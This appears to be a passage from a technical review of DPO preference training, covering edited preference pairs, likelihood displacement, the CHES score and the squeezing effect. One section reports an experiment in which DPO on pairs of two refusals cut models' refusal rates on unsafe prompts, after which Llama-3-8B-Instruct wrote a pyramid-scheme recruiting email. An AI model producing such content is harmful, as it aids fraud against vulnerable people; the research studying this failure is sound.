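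The pairs with the most shared text gave the best results, but only with APO-zero. APO-zero's best checkpoint on these pairs gained 7.65 points on the June questions, while DPO's best gained 0.55. On the August questions, DPO did about as well with the revisions as with the two ordinary kinds of pair. It is hard to draw a firm conclusion about DPO from either set of questions, because the same run looks harmful on one and helpful on the other.

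The control gives clearer evidence. Having GPT-4 Turbo write the preferred responses did not help, and with DPO it lowered the average score on both sets of questions. Imitating the revisions doesn't explain the gain either, because SFT on the revisions alone lowered the June average by 0.91 points. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues also report that the log-probabilities moved in very similar ways for the revisions and the control, even though the resulting models were very different. In these runs, how the two probabilities changed would have been a poor guide to what the model could do.

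The responses in these pairs differ by far more than one token, however. Turning one response into the other takes 1,108 character edits on average, so the experiment shows that moderate overlap can be useful, but not that DPO works well on pairs that are almost identical.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues use "contrast" to mean a relevant difference between two responses with few irrelevant ones. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on the open model of that name, cites their work as evidence that "high contrast pairs" are critical, but its developers increased contrast by making the rejected responses worse. Doing so widens the quality gap without necessarily making the texts more alike, so the two findings are compatible.

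### Minimal edits with the ordinary DPO loss

CLAIR's best results required a different loss, which leaves open whether ordinary DPO can benefit from edited pairs. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024) test this more directly in *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization*. They gave GPT-4 both responses from an existing pair and asked it to fix only what was wrong with the rejected one, using the preferred one as a guide. The edited version then replaced the original preferred response. Some of their experiments also use a modified loss, but the comparison below uses only ordinary DPO.

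| Test | Starting model | DPO, original pairs | DPO, edited pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, average accuracy | 59.0 | 61.3 | 63.4 |
| Mathematics, average accuracy | 47.6 | 48.3 | 49.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled, Llama-3-8B | 7.5 | 16.0 | 20.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled, Mistral-7B | 8.1 | 15.1 | 18.6 |
| Arena-Hard, Llama-3-8B | 2.6 | 17.6 | 16.8 |
| Arena-Hard, Mistral-7B | 2.2 | 13.6 | 15.9 |

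The question-answering and mathematics scores are for Llama-2-7B, and Arena-Hard is another benchmark in which a judge model compares answers. Ordinary DPO did better with the edited pairs on every test except Arena-Hard with Llama-3-8B. That model's raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 also fell from 14.8 to 14.4 percent, so its large length-controlled gain partly reflects shorter answers, which averaged 1,269 tokens instead of 1,713. The accuracy scores don't depend on a judge model's bias toward long answers, and they were higher with the edited pairs than with the original pairs or the starting model.

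Jiang and colleagues also divided about 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs into six equal groups by edit distance and trained Llama-3-8B on each group separately. With the original pairs, the length-controlled win rate was 7.68 percent for the closest group, rose to 10.50 percent in the middle and fell to 7.91 percent for the most distant group. Someone who saw only the results for the closer half of the groups might conclude that shared text was harming the model.

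Results from the edited pairs contradict that conclusion. Editing reduced the closest group's normalized distance from 0.57 to 0.45, yet its win rate rose to 10.82 percent, higher than that of any group of original pairs. The original close pairs may have done badly because the few differences between their responses didn't matter much. Editing brought the responses closer but made the remaining differences more relevant.

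Sharing text doesn't help if the differences that remain are irrelevant. Jiang and colleagues also tested pairs in which the model wrote the rejected response by continuing from the opening of the preferred one. These pairs share a beginning, but nobody chose the differences that follow. Training on them gave slightly worse results than training on ordinary pairs, with 60.9 percent accuracy in question answering and 47.8 percent in mathematics.

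Edited pairs suit mathematics because a single wrong step can spoil an otherwise good solution. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) sample two solutions to a problem. If one is right and the other wrong, they use the two as a pair. If both are wrong, they show the model the right answer, have it correct one of the solutions, and pair the corrected version with the original. They then train on the pairs with ordinary DPO.

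With this mixture, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved from an average of 17.9 to 22.2 percent on five mathematics benchmarks. Pairs selected from 16 samples per problem raised the average only to 20.7 percent, although there were more than twice as many of them. Pairs selected from just two samples, with no corrections, raised it to 21.7 percent. The corrected pairs therefore did no visible damage, but they added only half a point, which is about as much as the scores varied between runs.

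Another approach keeps the shared text out of the loss. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) describes a version of DPO in which the prompt includes everything the model wrote before its mistake. The preferred response is the replacement for the faulty passage, and the rejected response is the passage itself. Any shared ending is left out, so neither the shared beginning nor the ending can make both probabilities fall together. In its experiments, the paper instead uses the SFT objective on the corrected passages, and it leaves the comparison with DPO to future research.

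## When the model represents both responses alike

Two refusals can share little text, but a model may represent them in nearly the same way. Razin and colleagues argue that this similarity predicts a fall in the preferred response's probability better than shared text does. They use the vectors from which a model computes its probabilities to derive conditions for such a fall, and turn the result into a score for ranking preference pairs. They also describe a case in which training a model to refuse made it refuse less often.

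### How a single preferred word can lose probability

A language model computes the next token's probabilities in two stages. The main network turns the text so far, $x$, into its hidden embedding, $h_x$. The model also stores a list of numbers of the same length for every token $z$ in its vocabulary, the token's unembedding $W_z$. The inner product of the two lists is the token's score, and a standard formula, the softmax, turns all the scores into probabilities:

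$$\pi_\theta(z \mid x) = \frac{e^{\langle W_z,\, h_x\rangle}}{\sum_{z'} e^{\langle W_{z'},\, h_x\rangle}}$$

Moving the hidden embedding changes every token's score. Tokens with related meanings tend to have related unembeddings, so their scores often move together.

Razin and colleagues simplify the mathematics by assuming that training takes infinitely small steps and adjusts each hidden embedding directly. In a real network, training adjusts the weights, which in turn changes the embeddings.

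Suppose both responses are single tokens. A DPO step then moves the hidden embedding in the direction $W_{y^+} - W_{y^-}$. It also moves the preferred token's unembedding towards the hidden embedding and the rejected token's away from it. Let $p^+$ and $p^-$ be the two tokens' probabilities and $\bar W$ the average of all unembeddings, weighted by probability. The preferred token's log-probability changes at a rate proportional to

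$$\langle W_{y^+} - \bar W,\; W_{y^+} - W_{y^-}\rangle + (1 - p^+ + p^-)\,\lVert h_x\rVert^2$$

The first term comes from the movement of the hidden embedding and can be negative. It is lower when the preferred and rejected unembeddings are more closely aligned (with their lengths held fixed), and when the unembeddings of other probable tokens point along the difference between them. The tokens whose unembeddings point most strongly along this difference also gain the most. The second term comes from the movement of the unembeddings and is never negative.

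An invented example shows how this can favour the wrong answer. A model should prefer "No" to "Never", and the unembeddings of these two words differ only along a direction that runs from firm denial to agreement. Along this direction, "Never" is at −4, "No" at −2 and "Yes" at 6. "No" is closer to agreement than "Never", so training moves the hidden embedding towards agreement. The changes below are in units of the step size and exclude the movement of the unembeddings.

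| Token | Position | Probability before | Change in score | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 6 | 0.10 | +12 | +14.6 |
| No | −2 | 0.85 | −4 | −1.4 |
| Never | −4 | 0.05 | −8 | −5.4 |

The gap between "No" and "Never" widens, so the loss falls, but "Yes" is the only token that gains. Moving the unembeddings adds 0.20 times the squared length of the hidden embedding to the change for "No", so "No" loses probability overall if that squared length is below 7.

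Similarity between the two tokens isn't enough to make the preferred token's probability fall. If "No" and "Never" had identical unembeddings, the hidden embedding wouldn't move at all. The preferred token's probability can fall only if some third token is further along the direction of movement, as "Yes" is here.

This seems to contradict the analysis of gradient entanglement, which predicts that a preferred token rises at the position where two responses differ. The two accounts make different assumptions about what training can change. If training could adjust each token's score separately, a DPO step would raise the preferred token's score, lower the rejected one's and leave the others unchanged, so the preferred token could only gain probability. Razin and colleagues prove that it also can't lose probability when the hidden embedding is fixed and only the unembeddings change, because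 the first term in the formula then disappears. The original analysis of the squeezing effect also fixes the hidden embedding, so Razin and colleagues conclude that squeezing can't fully explain the falls. The earlier condition for a fall, on the inner product of the two gradients, still holds in their theory, and even a single preferred token can meet it when the hidden embedding changes.

### Preferring "No" to "Never"

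Razin and colleagues tested single-token training with statements from Persona, a dataset for testing models' attitudes. Each prompt asked whether the model would make a given statement, and some of the statements expressed the view that the ends justify the means. They first ran SFT on 1,000 of these prompts, with answers such as "No", "Never" or "Maybe" for statements that expressed the view and "Yes", "Sure" or "Certainly" for the others. They then ran 100 steps of DPO on one randomly chosen prompt, with β = 0.1, and did this ten times with different prompts. They discarded runs in which the loss rose at any step, which left between five and ten runs for each row below.

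| Model | Preferred over rejected | Largest fall of preferred token | Answers with a different meaning that gained | Preferred token after 100 steps, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | None | +0.18 |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes | Among the top three gains in one run of eight |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | None | +0.71 |
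| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Yes, Yeah | +0.84 |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | None | Not among the top three gains |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never | +0.86 |

When the two tokens had opposite meanings, the preferred token lost probability to other spellings of itself. When they had similar meanings, answers with a different meaning also gained probability, in line with the theory. Subtracting the representation of "Never" from that of "No" removes much of what the two have in common, including their negative meaning.

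The third column can overstate how much of the fall in probability lasted, because it gives the largest drop between any two steps, which may start from a peak reached during training. In four of the six rows, the preferred token was more probable after 100 steps than before the first. Displacement compares the model before and after training, so it did not occur in those four cases.

The gain for "Yes" in OLMo-1B was also temporary. After five steps of training to prefer "No" to "Never", "Yes" had gained in all eight runs, by 0.40 on average. By step 25, the largest gain was for lowercase "no" with a leading space, at 0.90 on average. By step 100, this token and its capitalized version had together gained 0.84, so the model ended up giving the intended answer in a different spelling.

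The early steps still matter because in ordinary DPO a model sees each pair only once or a few times, so training on a pair could end while the opposite answer is ahead. But the single-prompt experiment doesn't show that longer training makes a model settle on "Yes".

The initial SFT also affected the outcome. Without it, the probability of "No" in OLMo-1B fell only from 0.98 to 0.85, and none of the answers that gained the most probability were opposite in meaning. In Gemma-2B, "Yes" still gained probability without SFT when the model was trained to prefer "No" to "Never". IPO, another loss that depends on the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities, gave results much like DPO's for "No" and "Never" in OLMo-1B, including an early gain for "Yes" and a later one for "no".

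The unembeddings only partly support the theory. Razin and colleagues decomposed the difference between each preferred and rejected unembedding into a part along the preferred token's own direction and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part was larger in every case, which helps explain why unrelated tokens can gain probability. For "No" and "Never", it was larger by a much wider margin in Gemma-2B (3.14 against 0.16) than in OLMo-1B (2.26 against 1.62). Yet the probability of "No" fell far less in Gemma-2B, so the relative size of the two parts is not enough to predict how far the preferred token's probability will fall.

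### The CHES score

A longer response has a hidden embedding at every position, and each one affects how training changes the unembeddings. Training on the rejected response can therefore affect the preferred response through every pair of positions, one from each response. Each pair contributes the inner product of its two hidden embeddings multiplied by a coefficient. When this product is positive, it pushes the preferred response's probability down. Pairs of positions within the preferred response contribute the same kind of product, but a positive one pushes the probability up.

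The coefficients range from −2 to 2 and depend on the model's prediction errors at the two positions. One is positive, for example, when the same token comes next at both positions and the model gave it too little probability each time. Razin and colleagues found that on average over 69 percent of the coefficients were positive, across three models and two datasets. They simplify by setting every coefficient to 1. This gives the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score:

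$$\mathrm{CHES}_x(y^+, y^-) = \langle H^+, H^-\rangle - \lVert H^+\rVert^2$$

$$H^+ = \sum_{k=1}^{|y^+|} h_{x,\,y^+_{<k}}, \qquad H^- = \sum_{k=1}^{|y^-|} h_{x,\,y^-_{<k}}$$

$|y^+|$ is the number of tokens in the preferred response, and $h_{x,\,y^+_{<k}}$ is the hidden embedding after the prompt and the first $k-1$ tokens of that response. $H^+$ is the sum of these embeddings over all positions, and $H^-$ is the same sum for the rejected response. The first part of the score measures how strongly $H^+$ and $H^-$ align, and the second part subtracts the alignment of $H^+$ with itself. A higher score predicts a larger fall.

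The formula has the same form as the condition for gradient entanglement, with summed hidden embeddings in place of gradients. It takes less compute because it needs only one forward pass per response and no gradients.

Despite its name, the similarity score depends on which response is labelled as preferred. If $H^+$ is (3, 1) and $H^-$ is (4, 2), the inner product is 14 and the preferred response's squared norm is 10, so the score is 4. Swapping the labels changes the score to 14 − 20 = −6. The same two texts can therefore rank as risky with one labelling and safe with the other.

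Response length has a large effect on the score. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, over 99 percent of the inner products between hidden embeddings were positive, so a longer rejected response usually raises the score. Suppose two responses have the same average embedding, with norm 1. If the preferred response has 268 tokens and the rejected one has 564, the score is 268 × 564 − 268², or about 79,000. Swapping the labels changes the score to about −167,000.

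In one of the ten pairs with the highest CHES scores for Llama-3-8B in the UltraFeedback sample, the prompt asks what Denver will charge for two birdhouses. The preferred response correctly works out 32 dollars in 210 tokens, while the rejected one uses 425 tokens on proportions that don't help. The pair scores high even though the two responses differ widely in quality. In one of the ten lowest-scoring pairs, the preferred response is a full 508-token recipe for crab bisque, and the rejected one is a 16-token reply with no recipe.

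Razin and colleagues also define a length-normalized CHES score, which uses the average embedding of each response instead of the sum:

$$\overline{\mathrm{CHES}}_x(y^+, y^-) = \frac{\langle H^+, H^-\rangle}{|y^+|\,|y^-|} - \frac{\lVert H^+\rVert^2}{|y^+|^2}$$

In the example with identical averages, this score is zero whichever response is preferred.

Setting all the coefficients to 1 reverses the sign of the negative ones and gives full weight to tokens that the model already predicted almost with certainty, whose true coefficients are near zero. Experiments are therefore needed to tell whether the score still works.

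### Ranking pairs by their risk

To test the score, Razin and colleagues used it to rank a random sample of 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs. They took five groups of 512 pairs, one from the bottom, one from the top and one around each of the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. They then trained a model with DPO on each group separately for one epoch (16 updates at a batch size of 32) and measured how the average log-probability of the group's preferred responses changed.

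Ranking the groups by CHES score gave the same order as ranking them by the change in the preferred responses' probability. Preferred responses lost probability in groups with high scores and gained it in groups with low scores. The match held for OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B. Razin and colleagues report similar results with IPO and with AlpacaFarm, a dataset of human preferences.

They repeated the test with two other measures of similarity, the normalized edit distance and the inner product of the two responses' last hidden embeddings. Neither predicted the falls in the preferred responses' probability. At almost every percentile of these measures, that probability rose on average, and the few decreases were minor. The link with edit distance that Pal and colleagues had found in controlled settings did not hold in this more varied sample.

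This experiment used the score without length normalization, so the highest-scoring groups tended to contain longer rejected responses. Longer responses can also have larger changes in log-probability because they have more tokens. Ranking the groups by difference in length might have worked nearly as well, but Razin and colleagues did not include that comparison. The match shows that the score predicts falls over a short training run, but it doesn't show how much of the score's success comes from the embeddings' directions and how much from length.

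### Training to refuse, and refusing less

Developers often want a model that already refuses most unsafe requests to refuse them more consistently. Razin and colleagues tried this with Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using 435 prompts from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of unsafe requests. They used 85 percent of the prompts, about 370, for training. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt, and a judge model classified each answer as a refusal or not. If only one answer was a refusal, they labelled it as preferred. If both or neither were refusals, a reward model chose between them.

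Over 70 percent of the resulting pairs consisted of two refusals. In one such pair for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the prompt asked for an email recruiting retired women to a pyramid scheme. One answer declined to write the email and the other declined to help with a pyramid scheme. Because both answers refuse, a label favouring one of them doesn't indicate whether the model should refuse.

After one epoch of DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4 to 33.4 percent, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5 to 54.8 percent. Refusals fell by similar amounts on the test prompts. When asked again for the pyramid-scheme email, Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote one. Razin and colleagues stress that they trained the models only to refuse, not also to be helpful. They used the highest learning rate that still lowered the loss, 50 times the rate in their other DPO experiments, so refusal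 rates might fall less at a lower learning rate.

They then tested three remedies. The first added a retention term to the loss. The second used "gold" pairs, each containing a refusal and a non-refusal written by various models and labelled by people. The third trained only on the 5 percent of the original pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores. The table shows the average change in the preferred responses' log-probability and the effect on refusals.

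| Training | Log-probability, Gemma-2B-IT | Log-probability, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, all original pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| DPO with retention term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| DPO, gold pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |
| DPO, 5% with lowest scores | −45.7 | −27.7 | Higher than with retention term |

Filtering by CHES score led to more refusals than the retention term did, even though Razin and colleagues had tuned that term's strength to maximize the refusal rate. But the preferred responses still lost a great deal of probability after filtering, whereas the retention term made them more probable. If falling probability were itself the cause of the lost refusals, the retention term should have worked better.

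A more likely explanation is that filtering changed where the probability went. Pairs of two refusals and pairs of two compliant answers both tended to have high scores, so filtering left a larger share of pairs whose labels taught the model to refuse. Probability could then move from the exact wording of a preferred refusal to other refusals. In the original data, most pairs lowered the probability of one refusal in favour of another, and some of the lost probability went to compliance.

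The filtered model may also have kept its refusals partly because it trained on so little data. Five percent of 370 prompts is about 18 pairs, which fit in a single batch of 32, so one epoch is a single update, compared with about 12 for all the pairs. Training on a random 5 percent would show how much the smaller amount of training contributed, but the appendix lists no such control. Results were similar when Razin and colleagues kept up to 15 percent of the pairs, and refusals fell again when they kept more. Both explanations fit this pattern, because keeping more pairs adds riskier pairs and more updates.

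Another of their experiments makes it less likely that the amount of training is the whole explanation. They trained each model only on pairs of two refusals and, separately, only on pairs of two compliant answers. In both cases, refusal rates fell as they had on the full dataset. Pairs of two compliant answers made up less than 30 percent of the data, so even a fairly small set of same-type pairs did harm. This supports removing such pairs, but a developer could find them with the judge's labels alone. The experiment doesn't show that the CHES score would choose better pairs than that simpler rule.

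### How pairs affect one another

A preferred response can also lose probability because of training on other prompts. Razin and colleagues analyse this for single-token responses in a dataset where every prompt appears once. In their theory, different prompts have separate hidden embeddings but share the unembeddings, so a change for one prompt carries over to others. The effect of a second pair on the first is proportional to the inner product of the two prompts' hidden embeddings and to this coefficient:

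$$\alpha = \mathbb{1}[y^+ = \tilde y^+] - \mathbb{1}[y^+ = \tilde y^-] + \pi_\theta(\tilde y^- \mid x) - \pi_\theta(\tilde y^+ \mid x)$$

The tilde marks the second pair's responses, and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. All the inner products between prompts in the Persona data were positive, so a negative coefficient means the second pair makes the first pair's preferred token less likely.

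In the earlier example, the preferred answer is "No", and the probabilities are 0.85 for "No", 0.10 for "Yes" and 0.05 for "Never". A second pair that prefers "No" to "Never" has a coefficient of 1 + 0.05 − 0.85 = 0.20 and helps. One that prefers "Yes" to "No" has a coefficient of −1 + 0.85 − 0.10 = −0.25 and hurts. This can happen even when both labels are correct, since some questions should get a yes and others a no. A pair that prefers "Yes" to "Never" doesn't involve "No", but it still has a coefficient of −0.05. Each effect is small, but a large dataset has tens of thousands of other pairs.

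Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) observed such interference in practice in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. After one training step on a single pair, the preferred response became more likely and the rejected one less likely. A response similar in meaning to the preferred one also became noticeably more likely, while other responses barely changed. After one step on a whole dataset, many of the preferred responses became less likely. The researchers attribute this drop partly to connections in meaning between responses to different prompts.

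Under their theorem, a response gains probability when it wins its comparisons more often than the model predicts. A response that appears once and wins should therefore always gain, since the model can't predict a win with complete certainty. But the theorem leaves out interference, the effect of one response's gradient on another, so it rules out falls like those in Razin and colleagues' single-prompt runs. Interference can make falls more common, but a response can also lose probability without it.

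In newer models, preference training can shift hidden embeddings similarly across all prompts. In *ECHO*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) compared the final hidden embeddings of 17 models, including OLMo-3-7B, before and after preference training. Most of their runs used a loss that ranks responses by average log-probability per token, without a reference model. The embeddings for preferred and rejected responses moved in nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities of 0.83 to 0.996.

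In four runs where researchers measured its effect, the shared shift alone lowered the log-probabilities of both responses by 15 to 65 per token, while the gap between them changed by only 0.2 to 2.7 on average. Because the loss depends on the gap, it did little to limit the shift. In the worst cases, the shift pointed towards the unembedding of a single token, and the model repeated that token endlessly. Adding the shift to an untrained copy of the base model caused the same collapse, but adding random shifts of the same size did not.

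Fourteen of the 17 models collapsed under this loss, including OLMo-3-7B. Ordinary DPO also produced a shared shift but caused no collapse, even with three times the usual training. The work supports Razin and colleagues' emphasis on how hidden embeddings move during training, but it doesn't test CHES. A shift common to the whole dataset may also be hard to prevent by removing individual pairs.

### When a fall does harm

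Displacement can be benign or catastrophic, depending on which responses gain the lost probability. Razin and colleagues derive a formula for how any other response's probability changes, but its coefficients can be positive or negative, and they could not say in general which responses tend to gain. They therefore chose experiments with answers that are easy to classify, such as "Yes" and "No" or refusal and compliance.

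The harm from displacement depends on how many answers are acceptable. A request for a poem has many good responses, so if one becomes less likely, the probability can move to another good one. A mathematics problem has one right answer, and Razin and colleagues suggest that almost any displacement there is catastrophic. That is probably too strong for full solutions, because many wordings and methods can lead to the same answer, but it is more plausible for short answers.

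They also note that DPO has often improved models' ability to follow general instructions, which suggests that displacement is often benign in that setting. Li and colleagues treat a fall in both responses' probabilities as routine and harmless in itself. In their Llama-3.2-3B run, the log-probability of rejected responses fell by more than 30 per token. The lost probability went to ordinary tokens, and the model wrote nearly as fluently as before. The harm in the refusal experiment was in what the model agreed to write rather than in its fluency.

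### Tests of the score in ordinary chat training

Razin and colleagues left open whether filtering by CHES score helps with general instruction following. Chen and colleagues cite the filtering result as a sign of how much the choice of data matters, but that result comes from a refusal experiment covering only one narrow task with a few hundred prompts.

Pang and colleagues later tried the filter on UltraFeedback with Llama-3-8B. The table gives their AlpacaEval 2 results, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

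| Training | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 3.73% | 10.19% |
| DPO, all pairs | 9.37% | 16.77% |
| DPO, 90% of pairs kept by CHES | 8.13% | 13.91% |
| DPO, 50% of pairs kept by CHES | 6.16% | 11.93% |

Filtering lowered both win rates, and removing more pairs lowered them further. The estimated standard error for ordinary DPO is about 1.3 points, so the small drop in the length-controlled rate at 90 percent could be chance. The comparison is also uneven, because another group released the ordinary DPO model, while Pang and colleagues trained the filtered models themselves. They did not train a model on a random half of the data, so the loss at 50 percent could come simply from having fewer pairs. If they used the score without length normalization, the filter would also have favoured pairs with long preferred responses, which might have lowered the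 length-controlled rate.

Pang and colleagues measured win rates for these models, not changes in the preferred responses' probabilities. CHES may have correctly identified the pairs that cause displacement, but removing them may still have made the model worse at chat. That would fit Razin and colleagues' view that displacement is often benign in this setting and needs no remedy.

The filter also took Pang and colleagues 50 minutes on eight H100 GPUs to score UltraFeedback's 60,000 pairs, compared with about 40 minutes to train on all of them. Their 2026 test used Llama-3-8B, a 2024 model that Razin and colleagues had already used. Tests of CHES on models from 2025 or 2026 are hard to find, so how well the score works on them is uncertain.

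## Whether falling probabilities cost the model its abilities

Displacement alone doesn't mean that a model has lost any skill. In the refusal experiment, displacement did harm by making the model refuse less often, but that doesn't mean the model became worse at arithmetic. The third premise holds only if training on preference pairs damages the model's answers to other questions, in mathematics, coding or general knowledge. The usual explanation of how that could happen is the squeezing effect.

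### The squeezing effect

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2025) introduced the term to explain why long DPO runs make even the desired outputs less likely. The effect comes from the softmax. Suppose a model has to complete "The capital of Australia is" and gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.60, the right answer "Canberra" 0.25, "Melbourne" 0.13 and "Paris" 0.02. Training then lowers the probability of "Paris", the rejected answer.

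A gradient step changes every token's score. With a step size of 1 (far larger than in real training), it lowers the score of "Paris" by 0.98 and raises every other token's score by that token's probability. The score of "Sydney" rises by 0.60, that of "Canberra" by 0.25 and that of "Melbourne" by 0.13.

| | Sydney | Canberra | Melbourne | Paris |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.600 | 0.250 | 0.130 | 0.020 |
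| Only the score of "Paris" falls, by 0.98 | 0.608 | 0.253 | 0.132 | 0.008 |
| One gradient step against "Paris" | 0.696 | 0.204 | 0.094 | 0.005 |
| Five gradient steps against "Paris" | 0.978 | 0.017 | 0.006 | below 0.001 |
| One gradient step against "Sydney" | 0.451 | 0.360 | 0.166 | 0.023 |

After one step, "Paris" has lost 0.015 in probability and "Sydney" has gained 0.096. Most of that gain comes from "Canberra" and "Melbourne", although the training example mentioned neither. Each step makes the next more lopsided, because the score of "Sydney" rises by its own probability, which keeps growing. After five steps the right answer, "Canberra", has a probability below 2 percent, even though the model has only been taught, correctly, that the capital isn't Paris.

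The effect depends on the rejected token being improbable. A step against "Sydney", the favourite, raises all three of the other answers.

DPO also raises the probability of the preferred response, which limits where squeezing can start. At the first token where the two responses differ, the upward and downward pushes together leave the scores of all other tokens unchanged. Squeezing needs a context found only in the rejected response, so it can begin only after that token. Because the model uses the same parameters for all text, a step that strengthens the most likely continuation in one context can then do the same in others.

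Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 examples and tracked many kinds of response, including rephrasings of the preferred one. Nearly all of these responses became less likely during DPO, while the total log-probability of the model's top choice at each position rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs. The top choices don't necessarily form a good answer, and Ren and Sutherland suggest that this concentration of probability explains why some models repeat simple phrases after training. The effect is probably smaller in ordinary training, because a typical DPO run is much shorter than eight epochs.

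"Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning" also tests a way to prevent squeezing, which is to include the rejected responses in SFT so that they are no longer improbable when DPO begins. After four epochs of DPO, ChatGPT preferred this model's answers to the baseline's in 69 percent of comparisons, and Claude did so in 60 percent. Before DPO, the model had been slightly worse than the baseline. This is decent evidence that squeezing makes answers worse, but it comes from the judgments of ChatGPT and Claude, not from tests of ability.

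### Squeezing and close pairs

This mechanism doesn't require the two responses to be alike. If anything, squeezing is much more likely when the rejected response is one the model would almost never write. When two solutions differ by one digit, the differing digits share a context, so squeezing can't start there. Most of the tokens after the digit are likely under the model, and pushing down a likely token spreads its probability more widely.

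In *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) draw this conclusion for models that take both images and text. They blame "trivially wrong" rejected responses for unstable training. DPO reduces a pair's weight as its margin grows, but they argue that it does so too slowly for responses that are already improbable. Their method pushes less against such responses and keeps the push against harder ones. On MMMU, a benchmark of university-level questions with images, Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 70.2 before training, 71.1 after ordinary DPO and 74.6 with their method. They also changed the SFT stage, so the new weights don't account for all of the difference, though they report that the weights were the main cause.

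Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, likewise attributes squeezing to "improperly applied gradient ascent", meaning a badly chosen update that lowers some output's probability. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) adds that this update makes prediction errors grow fastest in the directions where the loss curves most sharply. It also treats squeezing and likelihood displacement as the same thing, but they are better kept separate because Razin and colleagues showed that a preferred token can lose probability for reasons other than squeezing.

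### The 3D-properties

An earlier account reaches a similar worry from the DPO loss itself. Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, describe three tendencies: a drastic drop in the rejected response's probability, a degradation of training into mere suppression of that response, and a dispersion of probability to responses outside the dataset. They start from how strongly the loss reacts to each of the two probabilities:

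$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial \pi^-}{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial \pi^+} = -\frac{\pi^+}{\pi^-}$$

If the preferred response has probability 0.12 and the rejected one 0.001, the DPO loss is 120 times as sensitive to the rejected probability as to the preferred one. As the rejected probability approaches zero, its gradient grows without limit and the gradient for the preferred response vanishes. Yan and colleagues conclude that DPO gradually stops improving the preferred response.

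The derivation is correct, but it doesn't establish its conclusion. Training adjusts parameters, not probabilities, and the effect of a parameter change on a probability is proportional to that probability, which cancels the factor of 120. DPO gives both responses' log-probabilities the same weight, as the formulas for gradient entanglement showed. The conclusion can still be right, because a response's gradient tends to grow as the response becomes unlikely.

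Yan and colleagues' toy model shows the predicted pattern. This small network chooses among ten responses to each of four prompts, and two of the responses never appear in the preference data. The preferred responses gained probability at first, but later declined along with the rejected ones, while the two unseen responses gained. When the preferred and rejected responses both started out fairly probable (0.12), the decline was mild and the best response peaked at about 0.6. But the training repeats the same few examples for hundreds of epochs, and Yan and colleagues say that the toy model exaggerates effects that are harder to see in real models.

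They also measured mathematical ability in two real models, Baichuan2-13B and Baichuan2-33B. The preferred solutions came from either the model itself or the dataset, and the rejected ones from either the model itself or Qwen1.5-7B, a weaker model. GPT-4 graded the trained models' solutions against reference answers. The table gives the share that earned full marks.

| Preferred solution | Rejected solution | Baichuan2-13B | Baichuan2-33B |
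|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | No preference training | 32.2% | 44.5% |
| Model's own | Model's own | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Dataset | Model's own | 32.9% | 44.2% |
| Model's own | Qwen1.5-7B | 28.3% | 44.5% |
| Dataset | Qwen1.5-7B | 26.8% | 46.6% |

DPO clearly reduced the 13B model's mathematical ability when the rejected solutions came from Qwen. This is consistent with squeezing, because a model is unlikely to write another model's solutions word for word. The 33B model lost no ability in the same setting. Both models did best when both solutions in a pair were their own. Two samples from one model usually share more text than solutions from different sources do, as Huang and Goyal's edit distances suggest, so similarity is an unlikely explanation for the losses here.

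### The two halves of the gradient

All of these accounts reason from the effect of a single push against a rejected response. In practice, each DPO step also pushes towards a preferred response, and training runs for thousands of steps. Wang, Wang and colleagues, in the 2026 revision of *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, separated the two pushes over a whole training run.

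After training finished, they collected the final model's answers to prompts outside the training set. For each of several copies of the model saved earlier in the run, they computed two gradients, one for raising the probability of the preferred responses and one for lowering that of the rejected ones. They then took the inner product of each with the gradient that would make the final answers more likely. A positive result means that this half of the update was moving the model towards its final answers.

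When Wang and colleagues trained a model only against unwanted responses, the result was positive throughout. Pushing a model away from some outputs can therefore steer it steadily towards others, as the squeezing account implies. In DPO, for prompts like those in the training data, the preferred half steered the model and the rejected half had no clear influence. For a different collection of helpfulness prompts, the preferred half steered the model early in training while the rejected half pulled the other way, and later the two exchanged roles. This exchange occurred in both Pythia-2.8B and Qwen3-1.7B.

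The opposing half of each pair was apparently useful, since win rates fell when they removed the rejected half early in training or the preferred half late. They warn that extending a single-step effect to the whole of training "can be misleading", and this applies to the Australian example above. Five unopposed steps against "Paris" ruin the answer, but DPO rarely leaves a push unopposed for long. Their method only identifies which half moved the model towards its final answers, and they too relied on win rates to judge whether those answers were any good.

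### A preregistered test on Qwen3.5-4B

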